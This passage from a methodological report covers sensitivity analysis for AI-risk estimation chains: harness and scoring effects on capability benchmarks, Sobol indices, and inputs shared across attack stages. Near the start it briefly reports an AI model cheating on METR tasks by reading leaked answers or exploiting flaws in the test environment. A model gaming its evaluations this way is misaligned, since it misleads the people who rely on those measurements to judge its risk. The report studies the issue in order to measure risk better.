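| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Under the standard scoring rule, the upper end of the confidence interval is 8 times the lower end. Changing the rule shifts the estimate by a factor of about 24 or more. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and it relied partly on other benchmark results to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also suspects that the prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the effect of the scoring rule may depend on the wording.

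How to score runs in which a system cheats depends on the risk that the chain estimates. Reading a leaked answer doesn't show that a system can do a long programming task. But if the risk is hacking, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment may be evidence of the relevant skill.

A harness can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, a gap of about 36 points. The best scores across several effort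 levels were 62.7% and 99.9%.

The harness also changed the effect of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort levels with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself and found a larger gap in percentage points.

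Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly distort the gap between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

The choice of harness does not always make this much difference. Messing reanalysed 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found that the model-by-harness effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This was still enough to make the confidence intervals overlap for all 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. The published intervals had separated four of those pairs.

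According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. An average of the two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, would do neither. A risk analyst should choose the harness closest to what attackers could use, which will often be the stronger one. If that is unclear, running the chain once for each harness and reporting both results is better than hiding the difference in one wide distribution.

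### What passes to the risk figure

A large error in the score may still matter little, depending on how strongly the risk figure responds to it. Let S be the score, S₀ its best estimate, R₀ the risk figure at that score, and c the slope of log risk, meaning the change in the natural logarithm of R for each additional point. Close to the best estimate, a straight line approximates the relationship:

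ln R ≈ ln R₀ + c × (S − S₀)

Only S is uncertain on the right-hand side, and multiplying a quantity by c multiplies its variance by c². The score therefore contributes

c² × variance of S

to the variance of log risk. If its error is independent of the other inputs, this adds to their contributions. The slope belongs to the whole risk figure, so when one score affects several risk factors, c is the sum of their separate slopes.

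An analyst can estimate the slope by taking two scores and dividing the difference in log risk by the difference in points. In the ransomware illustration, AI raised the expected damage from $8 million to $25 million a year. If the AI system scored 60 and a score of 0 meant no help from AI, the average slope would be ln(25/8)/60, or about 0.02 per point.

A standard error of 10 points, close to the single-judge result in the invented pilot, gives the score a variance of 100. With this variance, two different slopes lead to very different conclusions.

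| Slope per point | Effect of 10 more points on the risk figure | Contribution to the variance of log risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.2 times as high | 0.02² × 100 = 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 times as high | 0.1² × 100 = 1.0 |

In the running example, the number of attempts contributes 0.25 to the variance of log risk and the loss per success contributes 1.0. At the lower slope, the score would add less than a sixth as much as the number of attempts, so better testing would hardly narrow the risk estimate. At the higher slope, the score would add as much as the loss per success. A slope that steep is plausible near a threshold, such as one where a few more points mean an AI system can complete an attack instead of getting stuck halfway.

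Error in the score also raises the mean of the risk estimate, just as widening a lognormal distribution raises its mean. If the error is normally distributed, the mean is 2% higher at the lower slope and 65% higher at the upper slope.

Because the rule squares the standard error, understating the error understates its contribution by an even larger factor. If an analyst calculated a contribution of 0.04 from a standard error that was 53 to 70% too small, the correct contribution would be between 0.18 and 0.44. The analyst has to carry the effect of a change of harness through the chain separately. A gap of 36 points, as in the ARC Prize results, would double the risk figure at a slope of 0.02 and multiply it by 36 at a slope of 0.1, if the slope were constant over that range.

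The curve relating the score to log risk is often not straight near the best estimate, which can make the slope rule inaccurate. Suppose log risk is flat up to a score of 50 and then rises by 0.1 per point, and the best estimate is exactly 50 with a standard error of 10. The slope rule gives a contribution of 0 or 1.0, depending on which side of 50 the analyst measures the slope. Drawing scores from a normal distribution and passing each one through the curve gives 0.34. The rule is useful as a quick check, but when the slope changes within a standard error or two of the best estimate, the score should go into the simulation like any other input.

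### When the benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when systems solve nearly all of it, so further progress barely changes the score. A small difference in score then corresponds to a large difference in capability, which makes the slope much steeper. The standard error also becomes small, so an analyst who keeps the old slope will wrongly conclude that the score contributes almost no uncertainty.

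Suppose a test has 100 independent tasks of equal difficulty, and the share solved, q, follows a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%) as capability increases. Suppose each unit of capability multiplies the risk figure by 2.7. The standard error of q is then proportional to the square root of q(1 − q), while the slope of log risk with respect to q is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). Together, these two effects contribute 1/(100 × q(1 − q)) to the variance of log risk.

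| Share of tasks solved | Standard error | Slope per point | Contribution to the variance of log risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 3 points | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 1 point | 1.01 | 1.0 |

At a score of 99%, the standard error is a fifth of its value at 50%, but its contribution is 25 times as large. The calculation fails for a perfect score. Solving all 100 tasks suggests that the true success rate is at least about 97%, but it puts no upper limit on capability.

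The METR result, which is measured in hours, has the same problem. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite are designed to take a person 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data, and the upper end of the confidence interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than a year of continuous work.

Harder tasks are the best remedy. Until they exist, the analyst can estimate capability with the kind of model that Keller and colleagues recommend, and use that estimate in the chain instead of the percentage solved. For a system at the top of the scale, the data give only a lower bound on capability, so the analyst has to base the rest of the distribution on other benchmarks, the trend in earlier systems or expert judgement.

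## Calculating each input's share of the variance

Once every input has a distribution, including the capability score if the analyst lets it vary, the analyst can divide the variance of the risk figure among the inputs. Methods for doing this need anywhere from a handful of model runs to hundreds of thousands. Those that need few runs can mislead, even in the running example, R = N × p × H. Several of them make the probability of success, p, look as important as the loss per success, H, while the full calculation attributes much more of the variance to H.

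### Varying one input at a time

A tornado chart shows how much the risk estimate changes when one input moves from a low value to a high one while the others stay at their central values. Each input has a horizontal bar, and the bars are sorted with the longest on top, which gives the chart its funnel shape. For d inputs, the chart requires 2d + 1 runs, one for the central case and two for each input.

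In the running example, setting all three inputs to their medians gives $20.6 million. The bars depend on the low and high values the analyst picks.

| Input | 5th to 95th percentile | Length of bar | 40th to 60th percentile | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, loss per success | $4.0 million to $107 million | $103 million | $16.0 million to $26.6 million | $10.6 million |
| p, probability of success | $1.7 million to $63 million | $61 million | $15.7 million to $26.3 million | $10.7 million |
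| N, attempts per year | $9.1 million to $47 million | $38 million | $18.2 million to $23.4 million | $5.2 million |

With the wide range, the bar for H is two thirds longer than the bar for p. With the narrow range, the bar for p is very slightly longer, because that range leaves out the long upper tail that makes H so uncertain.

The chart also leaves out every case in which two inputs are high together. The longest bar ends at $107 million, but about one in ten Monte Carlo draws exceeds that, and those draws account for more than half of the mean. With all three inputs at their 95th percentiles, the loss is $745 million.

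Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, make the same objection geometrically. If two inputs have the same range, their possible combinations fill a square, and a one-at-a-time analysis stays inside the circle that touches all four sides, so it misses the corners. With three inputs, the corresponding ball fills 52% of the cube. With ten, according to a summary by Saltelli (2016), the analysis leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. These figures somewhat overstate the problem for inputs with peaked distributions, because the corners then hold less of the probability than of the volume. When the inputs are multiplied together, though, the largest losses are in one of those corners.

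A tornado chart can miss every input that matters. Suppose a developer has two safeguards, either of which would stop an attack that otherwise costs $100 million, and each has an independent 10% chance of a hidden flaw that disables it. In the central case, neither has a flaw and the loss is zero. Adding a flaw to one safeguard leaves the loss at zero because the other still works. Both bars therefore have zero length, although the two flaws account for all of the uncertainty in the loss.

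### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris published a method in 1991 that still changes one input at a time, but from many starting points.

1. Divide each input's range into a few levels, evenly spaced in percentiles.
2. Start from a random combination of levels and run the model.
3. Move one input by a fixed step and run the model again. The change in the output, divided by the step, is an elementary effect.
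4. Leave that input at its new value and move the next one, until every input has moved once.
5. Repeat from a new random start, usually 5 to 15 times in all.

With d inputs, each repetition takes d + 1 runs, so ten repetitions with 31 inputs take 320 runs. The method ranks inputs by the mean absolute value of their elementary effects. The standard deviation of an input's elementary effects shows how much the effect depends on the starting point. A large standard deviation means that the input interacts with others or that the output responds to it nonlinearly, but the method cannot distinguish between the two.

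The simplest grid for the running example has two levels per input, the 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives eight combinations. Moving H from low to high adds $3.7 million when N and p are both low and $717 million when both are high. The tornado chart shows only one effect for H, which lies between these two. Morris screening therefore reveals the interactions, but the average effects on this grid are $224 million for p, $220 million for H and $160 million for N. H no longer ranks first because this grid includes only the extremes of each distribution. With many levels and small steps between the same percentiles, H's average effect is about 40% larger than p's.

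Morris screening is most useful for finding inputs that have little effect anywhere in the input ranges, so that analysts can leave them out of an analysis that needs more computation. It doesn't give each input's share of the variance.

### Correlation and regression

An analyst who has already run a Monte Carlo simulation can correlate each input with the output without any more runs. When the inputs are independent, the squared correlation is the share of the output's variance that a linear fit to that input explains. In the running example, the squared correlations are 0.06 for N, 0.13 for p and 0.37 for H.

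They add up to 0.57, so a linear regression on all three inputs would leave 43% of the variance unexplained. This unexplained share is the first figure to check when judging a regression-based analysis. If it is large, the effects are curved or the inputs interact, and the coefficients describe only part of the uncertainty. For example, an input with a U-shaped effect can have zero correlation with the output and still strongly affect it.

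Rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the sorted list. It works for any relationship that always rises or always falls, even a curved one, and a few extreme draws can't dominate it. That resistance to extremes is a drawback when risk is measured in dollars, because the largest loss ranks only one place above the second largest, however many millions separate them. In the running example, the rank correlations of p and H with R are nearly equal, at about 0.64, and that of N is about 0.3. Rank correlation behaves more like an analysis on a log scale, which orders these inputs differently from an analysis in dollars.

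Correlations and regression coefficients have remained common in practice. *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier studies of climate-economy models that used methods similar to its own, and all three analyzed their simulations with one of these measures.

### First-order and total indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, do not assume that the output follows a straight line. Iooss, Ribatet and Marrel (2008), in *Global sensitivity analysis of stochastic computer models with joint metamodels*, start from an identity that splits the variance of an output Y in two for any input Xᵢ:

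Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) + E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)]

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output for a given value of Xᵢ. The first term measures how much this average moves as Xᵢ changes. The second is the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned Xᵢ. The first-order index is the first term as a share of the whole:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

It is the share of the variance that learning Xᵢ alone should remove. The total index reverses the situation. Someone learns every input except Xᵢ, written X₋ᵢ, and the index is the share of the variance that should remain:

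Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

*Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models* (Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud, 2016) gives the total index of Xᵢ as 1 minus the share of the variance that all the other inputs explain together. For independent inputs, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index, and the difference is the share of the variance from interactions that involve Xᵢ.

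For the two safeguards, each flaw has a first-order index of 9% and a total index of 91%. Checking one safeguard will probably show that it works, which would settle the risk estimate, but that outcome was already likely, so the expected reduction in variance is small. If the analyst knows everything about one safeguard but leaves the other unchecked, most of the variance remains on average.

The first-order index is suited to choosing a single input to study, and the total index to deciding whether to fix an input at one value. Both are averages over what the analyst might learn. In the running example, the standard deviation of R is $100 million, and learning H would remove 37% of the variance on average. But if H turned out to be $5.2 million, its 95th percentile, the standard deviation would rise to about $151 million, because the remaining uncertainty about N and p would involve more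 money. Learning H has roughly a one-in-nine chance of increasing the standard deviation of R.

### Estimating the indices by sampling

Calculating the indices directly from their definitions would require a separate simulation for every value of every input. Anderson and colleagues estimate that this brute-force approach takes nd² runs, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of draws in a simulation. They write N for the number of draws, but N already stands for attempts in the running example. A better design reuses the same runs for all the indices.

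1. Draw n random combinations of the inputs and store them in a matrix A, with one row per combination and one column per input. Draw n more for a second matrix, B.
2. For each input i, copy A and replace its column i with column i from B. Call the result ABᵢ.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the d mixed matrices. Call the outputs f(A), f(B) and f(ABᵢ).
4. For the first-order index, average f(B) × (f(ABᵢ) − f(A)) over the rows and divide by the variance of the output.
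5. For the total index, average (f(A) − f(ABᵢ))² / 2 over the rows and divide by the variance of the output.

The fourth step works because matching rows of B and ABᵢ have only input i in common. If their outputs tend to be high together, input i must be the reason. Matching rows of A and ABᵢ differ only in input i, so any difference between their outputs comes from that input. The squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is, on average, twice the distribution's variance, which explains the division by 2.

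In the running example, suppose one row of A contains 80 attempts, a 10% chance of success and a loss of $2 million per success, which gives R = $16 million. The matching row of B contains 150 attempts, a 30% chance and a loss of $0.5 million, which gives R = $22.5 million. Replacing one value at a time in A's row with the value from B changes R from $16 million to $30 million for the number of attempts (N), $48 million for the probability (p) and $4 million for the loss per success (H). Half the squared differences are 98, 512 and 72, in squared millions of dollars. The value for p is the largest in this row, but over many rows the averages approach about 2,700 for N, 4,600 for p and 7,700 for H. Dividing these averages by the variance of about 10,000 gives the total indices.

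Each row takes d + 2 runs, five in this case, so the whole analysis takes n(d + 2) runs. Milton and Brown (2025) warn in *Sobol' Matrices for Multi-Output Models with Quantified Uncertainty* that accurate indices may need more than 10,000 samples. With 10,000 rows, the ten expert-estimated inputs of SaferAI's ransomware scenario would require 120,000 runs, a trivial amount of computation for a chain that only multiplies. Analysts often replace ordinary random numbers with a Sobol sequence, which spreads the points more evenly and usually needs fewer rows for the same accuracy.

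The method assumes that the columns are independent, but in SaferAI's simulation all the values in a draw come from the same expert, so swapping a column would mix experts. The analyst can avoid this by giving the expert's identity its own column and filling the other columns with percentiles. The simulation then converts each percentile to a value using the chosen expert's distribution for that input.

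The analyst can also estimate first-order indices from an ordinary Monte Carlo sample. The analyst sorts the draws by one input, cuts them into perhaps 50 equal slices, averages the output within each slice, and divides the variance of these averages by the total variance. Anderson and colleagues use a refined version of this method, which needs no runs beyond the original simulation. Slicing by one input does not give its total index.

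### Confidence intervals

Sampling error can change a ranking, so every estimated index needs a confidence interval, usually calculated with the bootstrap. The analyst draws n rows at random from the n existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates every index, which takes no new model runs. The d + 2 outputs from a row have to stay together, because the index calculation compares them. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for an index form its confidence interval.

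When the intervals for two inputs overlap, their order may still be clear, because both indices come from the same rows and share some of their errors. Bootstrapping the difference between the two indices tests the order directly.

Heavy tails make the intervals less reliable. In the running example, 10,000 independent draws estimate the variance of R with a standard error of about 25%, and reducing this to 5% takes about 240,000 draws. A few enormous losses contribute much of the variance, and a sample may contain too many or too few of them. The bootstrap only resamples losses already in the sample, so its intervals may be too narrow when the largest losses are missing. Doubling n and checking whether the indices change is a useful test. Subtracting the average from all outputs before the fourth step also makes the first-order estimates less noisy.

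### The exact answer for a product

If a chain only multiplies independent inputs, we can calculate each input's share of the variance without sampling. Let mᵢ be the mean of input i, and let cᵢ² be its variance divided by mᵢ². This ratio measures relative uncertainty, so it is the same whether the input is in dollars or millions of dollars.

The mean of the product is the product of the means, which can be called m. The mean of an input's square is mᵢ²(1 + cᵢ²), and since the inputs are independent, the mean of R² is the product of these terms. Subtracting m² gives the variance:

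Var(R) = m² × [(1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²)…(1 + c_d²) − 1]

If someone learns input i, the expected value of R is that input multiplied by the means of all the others. The variance of this expected value is m²cᵢ². Dividing it by Var(R) gives the first-order index:

Sᵢ = cᵢ² / [(1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²)…(1 + c_d²) − 1]

For the total index, the other inputs are known and only input i varies. The remaining variance is the variance of input i times the squares of the other inputs. Averaging over those inputs multiplies the numerator by (1 + cⱼ²) for each of them:

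Tᵢ = Sᵢ × the product of (1 + cⱼ²) over all inputs j other than i

For a lognormal input, c² is exp(σ²) − 1, which gives 0.284 for N and 1.718 for H. Beta(1,3) has a variance of 0.0375 and a mean of 0.25, so c² is 0.6 for p. The denominator is 1.284 × 1.6 × 2.718 − 1, or 4.585.

| Input | c² | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, attempts per year | 0.284 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| p, probability of success | 0.600 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
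| H, loss per success | 1.718 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Sum | | 0.57 | 1.50 |

The first-order indices equal the squared correlations here because the expected value of a product is a linear function of each input. The two can differ in models where that relationship is not linear.

The 43% of the variance that the first-order indices leave out comes from interactions between inputs. Multiplying out the denominator gives the three separate c² terms, a term for each pair of inputs, and one for all three together. The pair p and H accounts for 22% of the variance, N and H for 11%, N and p for 4%, and the three-way term for 6%.

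### Why products interact so strongly

The dollar effect of changing one factor depends on the size of the others. With 100 attempts a year, raising the probability of success, p, from 10% to 20% adds $5 million if the cost per success, H, is $0.5 million, and $50 million if H is $5 million. Part of the variance therefore disappears only when both p and H are known, and neither first-order index includes it.

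Each input's total index includes all the variance from its interactions with other inputs. The sum of the total indices therefore counts the variance from each pair twice and the three-way term three times, which is why it comes to 1.50. For the same reason, it is misleading to report that "H accounts for 77% of the uncertainty and p for 46%."

Interactions contribute little variance when the inputs are well known. With three factors that are each uncertain by about 10% (c² = 0.01), interactions account for only 1% of the variance. Their share grows quickly as the ranges widen and the chain gets longer. With ten independent lognormal factors, each as uncertain as N, interactions account for 75% of the variance, and each factor has a first-order index of 2.5% and a total index of 24%. Someone who looked only at the first-order indices might conclude that none of the ten factors matters and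 fix several of them at constant values, which would remove much of the real uncertainty from the risk estimate.

In a pure product of independent inputs, the first-order and total indices always rank the inputs in the same order, because both increase with c², but the gaps between inputs differ. In the running example, H's first-order index is six times N's, but its total index is less than three times N's. N's total index of 27% is a reason not to fix N at a single value, even though its first-order index is only 6%.

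Many chains include operations other than multiplication. An uplift calculation subtracts one product from another, and a model of several attack scenarios adds products together. The closed form then applies only to the separate products, so the indices for the whole chain have to come from sampling.

### When each run is slow

Some chains contain a simulator that takes minutes or hours per run, which makes 50,000 runs impractical. The analyst then usually fits a surrogate model, which is a fast approximation, to a few hundred runs of the real model and calculates the indices on the surrogate. Iooss and colleagues list polynomials, splines, neural networks and Gaussian processes as common choices of surrogate.

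Hart and colleagues compared two kinds of surrogate on a product of 15 factors whose exact indices are known. They fitted each kind to samples of between 100 and 1,000 runs and repeated every fit 500 times. The two performed about equally well and improved with more runs. However, the test measured only the relative sizes of the first-order indices, and one of the surrogates was additive, meaning that it summed a separate curve for each input and so could not represent interactions. For the running example, the best additive surrogate would give N a share of 0.11, p 0.23 and H 0.66. These shares are in the right order but omit the 43% of the variance due to interactions. Checking the surrogate's predictions against fresh runs of the real model would reveal the problem.

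Milton and Brown's method uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate. The Gaussian process provides an error estimate at each point, which the method uses to calculate a standard error for every index. This helps when runs are scarce, but the standard errors are only as reliable as the surrogate's statistical assumptions.

Averaging over a simulator's built-in randomness can hide the effect of an uncertain input. Hart and colleagues give the example of the output μ + σW, where μ and σ are uncertain inputs and W is random noise with a mean of zero. Averaging over the noise leaves only μ, so σ gets an index of zero however uncertain it is. Similarly, in a risk chain, an input that affects only how much losses vary from year to year gets an index of zero when the output is the average loss. An analyst who also reports the loss in a bad year needs a second set of indices for that figure.

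### How the ranking changed in a climate model

DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus, is also a chain, in which economic growth produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming causes damage. One of its outputs is the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from one more ton of emissions. In 2008 Nordhaus varied eight major inputs one at a time, from one to six standard deviations above their means.

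Anderson and colleagues re-examined these results and found that part of the ranking depended on the step size. In their table, moving productivity growth by two standard deviations raises the social cost of carbon from $28 to $48, while moving climate sensitivity (the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) raises it to $46. At three standard deviations, climate sensitivity has the larger effect, raising it to $53, compared with $51 for productivity growth. Their text orders the two inputs differently from the table at some steps, but in both, the order changes with the step size.

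When all eight inputs varied together, with Nordhaus's distributions, interactions between pairs accounted for 42% of the variance of the social cost of carbon and 61% of the variance of emissions in 2105. The strongest interaction for emissions was between climate sensitivity and a coefficient in the damage formula. In the one-at-a-time table, moving either of these inputs by one standard deviation changes emissions by only about 1%.

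A further experiment varied all 51 inputs by up to 10% in either direction. None of Nordhaus's eight inputs ranked first for any of the five outputs that Anderson and colleagues examined, and only two were among the top ten for the social cost of carbon. The top two for the social cost of carbon, the share of production due to capital and the exponent in the damage formula, were not on his list. This is evidence that choosing the inputs in advance can leave out important ones. It is weaker evidence against one-at-a-time analysis, because the experiment also replaced his distributions with equal percentage ranges and ranked the inputs by the delta index, which compares whole distributions.

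A separate project applied Sobol indices to DICE. *Sobol's Method and the DICE Model* (Reed, 2012) reports results for 31 inputs from more than 8 million runs, which implies at least 240,000 rows. The output was the total cost of climate damage and cutting emissions, under a policy that delays most of the cuts.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent in the damage formula | 11% | 59% |
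| Climate sensitivity | 8% | 46% |
| Savings rate | 6% | 38% |
| Initial productivity growth | 4% | 31% |
| Population limit | 3% | 22% |
| Initial change in carbon intensity | 1% | 14% |

The pattern resembles that of a long product, with the six first-order indices adding up to only 33% and the total indices to 210%. The damage exponent has the largest index of both kinds, and it is again the input missing from Nordhaus's selection.

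Butler, Reed and colleagues published the full study in 2014 as *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models*. They first reproduced Nordhaus's one-at-a-time ranking for temperature with their own version of the model, so a programming difference is unlikely to explain their later results. They concluded that a one-at-a-time analysis of a few preselected inputs can misclassify the important ones and misdirect research money. Miftakhova (2019), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Optimal Climate Policies*, used a polynomial surrogate for DICE and likewise concluded that only a global analysis of all the inputs is trustworthy.

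The percentages are less certain than the conclusion. Butler and colleagues do not claim that their input ranges represent probabilities, so the indices describe how the model responds over those ranges, not what experts believe. The indices also change with the policy. Under Reed's strategy for keeping warming to 2°C, the savings rate has the largest first-order index, at 34%, and the total index of climate sensitivity falls from 46% to 18%.

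## Inputs that feed several stages or move together

The swapping method and the formula for a product both assume that the inputs are independent and that the analyst looks at the chain as a whole. But one uncertain quantity, such as the error in a capability score, often enters at several stages. If the score understates how well an AI system can hack, criminals who use the system will probably do better than expected at getting into a network, running their malware and moving between machines.

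When each team analyses its own stage of a chain and reports an output with a range, it is easy to combine the ranges as if the outputs were independent. Both the final uncertainty and the ranking of inputs can then be badly wrong, even if every team analysed its own stage correctly.

### One error in five attack steps

Suppose an attacker has to succeed at five steps, so the overall probability of success is the product of five step probabilities. Let C be the error in the estimate of the AI system's capability, with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). For each step i,

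ln pᵢ = ln mᵢ + 0.3 × C + eᵢ

Here mᵢ is the median probability for the step, and eᵢ is an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. eᵢ represents uncertainty specific to that step, such as how many firms have fixed a certain software flaw.

At each step, capability C and the separate error eᵢ each contribute 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance, so capability explains half of it. The sum of the five logarithms is a constant plus 1.5 × C plus the five errors. The errors contribute 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 to the variance of this sum. C contributes 1.5² = 2.25, or 83% of the total of 2.70, because its slopes are added before being squared.

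| | Steps treated as independent | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the capability error | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| Variance from the five step errors | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total variance of the log probability | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| Share due to capability | 50% | 83% |
| Middle 90% for the overall probability | 0.05% to 1.2% | 0.02% to 3.6% |

The last row assumes a median success probability of 30% for each step, or 0.24% for the whole attack. Treating the steps as independent gives a third of the true variance and lowers the mean probability of success from about 0.9% to 0.4%.

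A shared input matters more in a longer chain because its contribution to the variance grows with n², where n is the number of steps, while the contribution of the separate errors grows only with n. If the slope on C were 0.1 instead of 0.3, capability would explain 10% of the variance at each step, but 36% after five steps and 53% after ten. An analyst who screened each stage separately could easily discard the input that contributes most to the final variance.

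SaferAI asks experts for conditional probabilities, but this does not solve the problem because the experts can still share errors. If they all underestimate the AI system, they may set every conditional probability too low.

Shared steps can distort a risk estimate even when no input is uncertain. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting into a network and, once inside, has two independent ways to reach the data, each with a 50% chance of working. Each complete route then has a 30% chance of success, and combining the two as if they were independent gives 51%. The correct figure is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%, where 0.75 is the chance that at least one way works once the attacker is inside. The two routes aren't independent because both fail if the attacker never gets in. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the shared steps directly.

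In their cyber models, the benchmark score is a shared input, and Murray and colleagues point out that conditioning on it helps capture the dependence between steps. An analyst who varies the score has to be careful, because the models use two benchmarks. For the best AI systems of the time, the Cybench score came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the BountyBench score came from OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model.

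If three of the five steps depended on one score and two on the other, drawing the two errors independently would give capability a contribution of 0.9² + 0.6² = 1.17. If both scores reflect the same underlying error, the contribution should be (0.9 + 0.6)² = 2.25. For a single AI system, the correct value is probably between these two, since the benchmarks test overlapping skills.

### When the effects cancel

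A shared input can also affect every stage but leave the final risk estimate unchanged, because its effects cancel out. Suppose attackers use an AI system to find flaws in software, and defenders use the same system to detect intrusions. If the system is better than expected, more attackers get in, but a smaller share of them go unnoticed long enough to do damage.

Suppose the capability error has a standard deviation of 1. The log of the attackers' success rate has a slope of 0.5 on that error, and the log of the share of intrusions that defenders miss has a slope of −0.5. Each log also has its own independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Capability then contributes 0.25 of the 0.34 variance at each stage, or 74%. When the two rates are multiplied, the capability effects cancel, leaving a variance of 0.18 from the independent errors. An analyst who treated the stages as independent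 would get a variance of 0.68, nearly four times too high, and would recommend better capability tests that could not narrow the risk estimate.

Exact cancellation is a strong assumption, however. If the defenders' slope were −0.3, capability would contribute 18% of the final variance. It would contribute the same share if the slopes cancelled on average but their sum were uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Capability would then affect the variance only through its interaction with the slopes, giving it a first-order index of zero and a total index of 18%. Dismissing a shared input because its effects cancel therefore requires evidence about both slopes.

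In the ransomware illustration, damage is $8 million without AI and $25 million with it, a ratio of about 3.1. The loss per success is the same in both cases, so uncertainty about it doesn't affect the ratio. It does affect the difference in dollars, which doubles if the loss per success doubles. If the analyst simulates the two cases separately and draws a new loss for each, with a log standard deviation of 1, the separate draws alone will make the middle 90% of the ratio run from about 0.3 to 32.

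### Tracing variance back to the original inputs

The remedy is to run the whole chain together. In each repetition, the analyst draws every original input once and passes the same value to every stage that uses it. The sensitivity analysis then divides the variance among the original inputs (C and the five separate errors) instead of the five step probabilities.

Dividing it among the step probabilities would not work. All five contain C, so the logarithms of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Learning one probability exactly would also give information about the other four, and would remove 60% of the final variance on average. This holds for each step, so the five first-order indices add up to 300%.

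People who manage a project by stages may still want one figure for each stage, which grouped indices provide. Milton and Brown define the closed index of a group as the share of the variance that the group's inputs explain together, including their interactions with each other. As with a single input, the group's total index equals 1 minus the closed index of all inputs outside the group.

In the running example, the number of attempts N and the probability of success p together determine the number of successful attacks. Their closed index is 0.23, somewhat more than the sum of their first-order indices because it includes their interaction. Their total index is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. Adding the separate total indices of N and p would give 0.73, which double-counts their interactions.

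Grouped indices take fewer runs to calculate than indices for separate inputs. The analyst swaps all the columns of a group at once, so g groups require n(g + 2) runs, where n is the number of rows. The ten inputs of SaferAI's ransomware scenario fall naturally into three groups: attack numbers, attack steps and damage. With 10,000 rows, the three groups need 50,000 runs instead of the 120,000 for ten separate inputs.

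Each input can belong to only one group, so a shared input needs a group of its own. In the five-step example, the separate step errors together account for 17% and capability for 83%. If the analyst grouped capability with the first step because it appears there first, that step would seem to account for 87%.

In a large chain, it may not be obvious which inputs the stages share. Milton and Brown extend Sobol indices to the correlations between outputs, so an analyst can apply them to the stage outputs and see which inputs cause the correlations. The covariance between any two of the five steps is 0.09, and all of it comes from C. The method requires the original inputs to be independent.

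### When different teams run the stages

Sometimes nobody can run the whole chain because different organizations hold its parts. An evaluation laboratory may have the test results, a security firm the attack model and an insurer the loss data. Amaral, Allaire and Willcox (2014), in *A decomposition-based approach to uncertainty analysis of feed-forward multicomponent systems*, addressed this problem for engineering systems whose components pass results forward but never back.

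Their smallest example has three independent standard normal inputs. One component adds the first and second inputs, another adds the second and third, and a final component adds the two results. Each intermediate result has a variance of 2, so treating them as independent gives a final variance of 4. The correct variance is 6, because the second input enters the final sum twice and contributes 2² = 4, while the other two contribute 1 each. The second input accounts for half the variance of each intermediate result and two thirds of the variance of the final output.

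Their method recovers the lost dependence without running the components together:

1. Each team runs its own component over a deliberately wide range of inputs and stores the inputs with the outputs.
2. When the real input distributions become available, the team reweights the stored runs, giving more weight to those that the real distributions make more likely.
3. To join two components, the analyst matches their results on the shared input. For each of its values, the analyst combines the outputs that the two components give for that value.
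4. The next component's runs are reweighted to fit this joint distribution, and so on to the end of the chain.

The third step is possible only if the teams record the value of the shared input with each output. An evaluation laboratory should therefore hand over the individual draws of the estimated success rate, each labelled with its capability value. A histogram of the estimates lacks the information needed to connect them with later stages.

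Dividing the work among teams reduces accuracy. For the same number of runs per component, Amaral and colleagues got larger errors than with an ordinary simulation of the whole system. In one test, 256 stored runs were equivalent to about 220 when the initial guess at the inputs was good, and about 40 when it was poor. They present this loss of accuracy as a trade-off for letting teams work separately. The method also does not cover feedback, which limits its use for AI risk if, for example, successful attacks attract more attackers.

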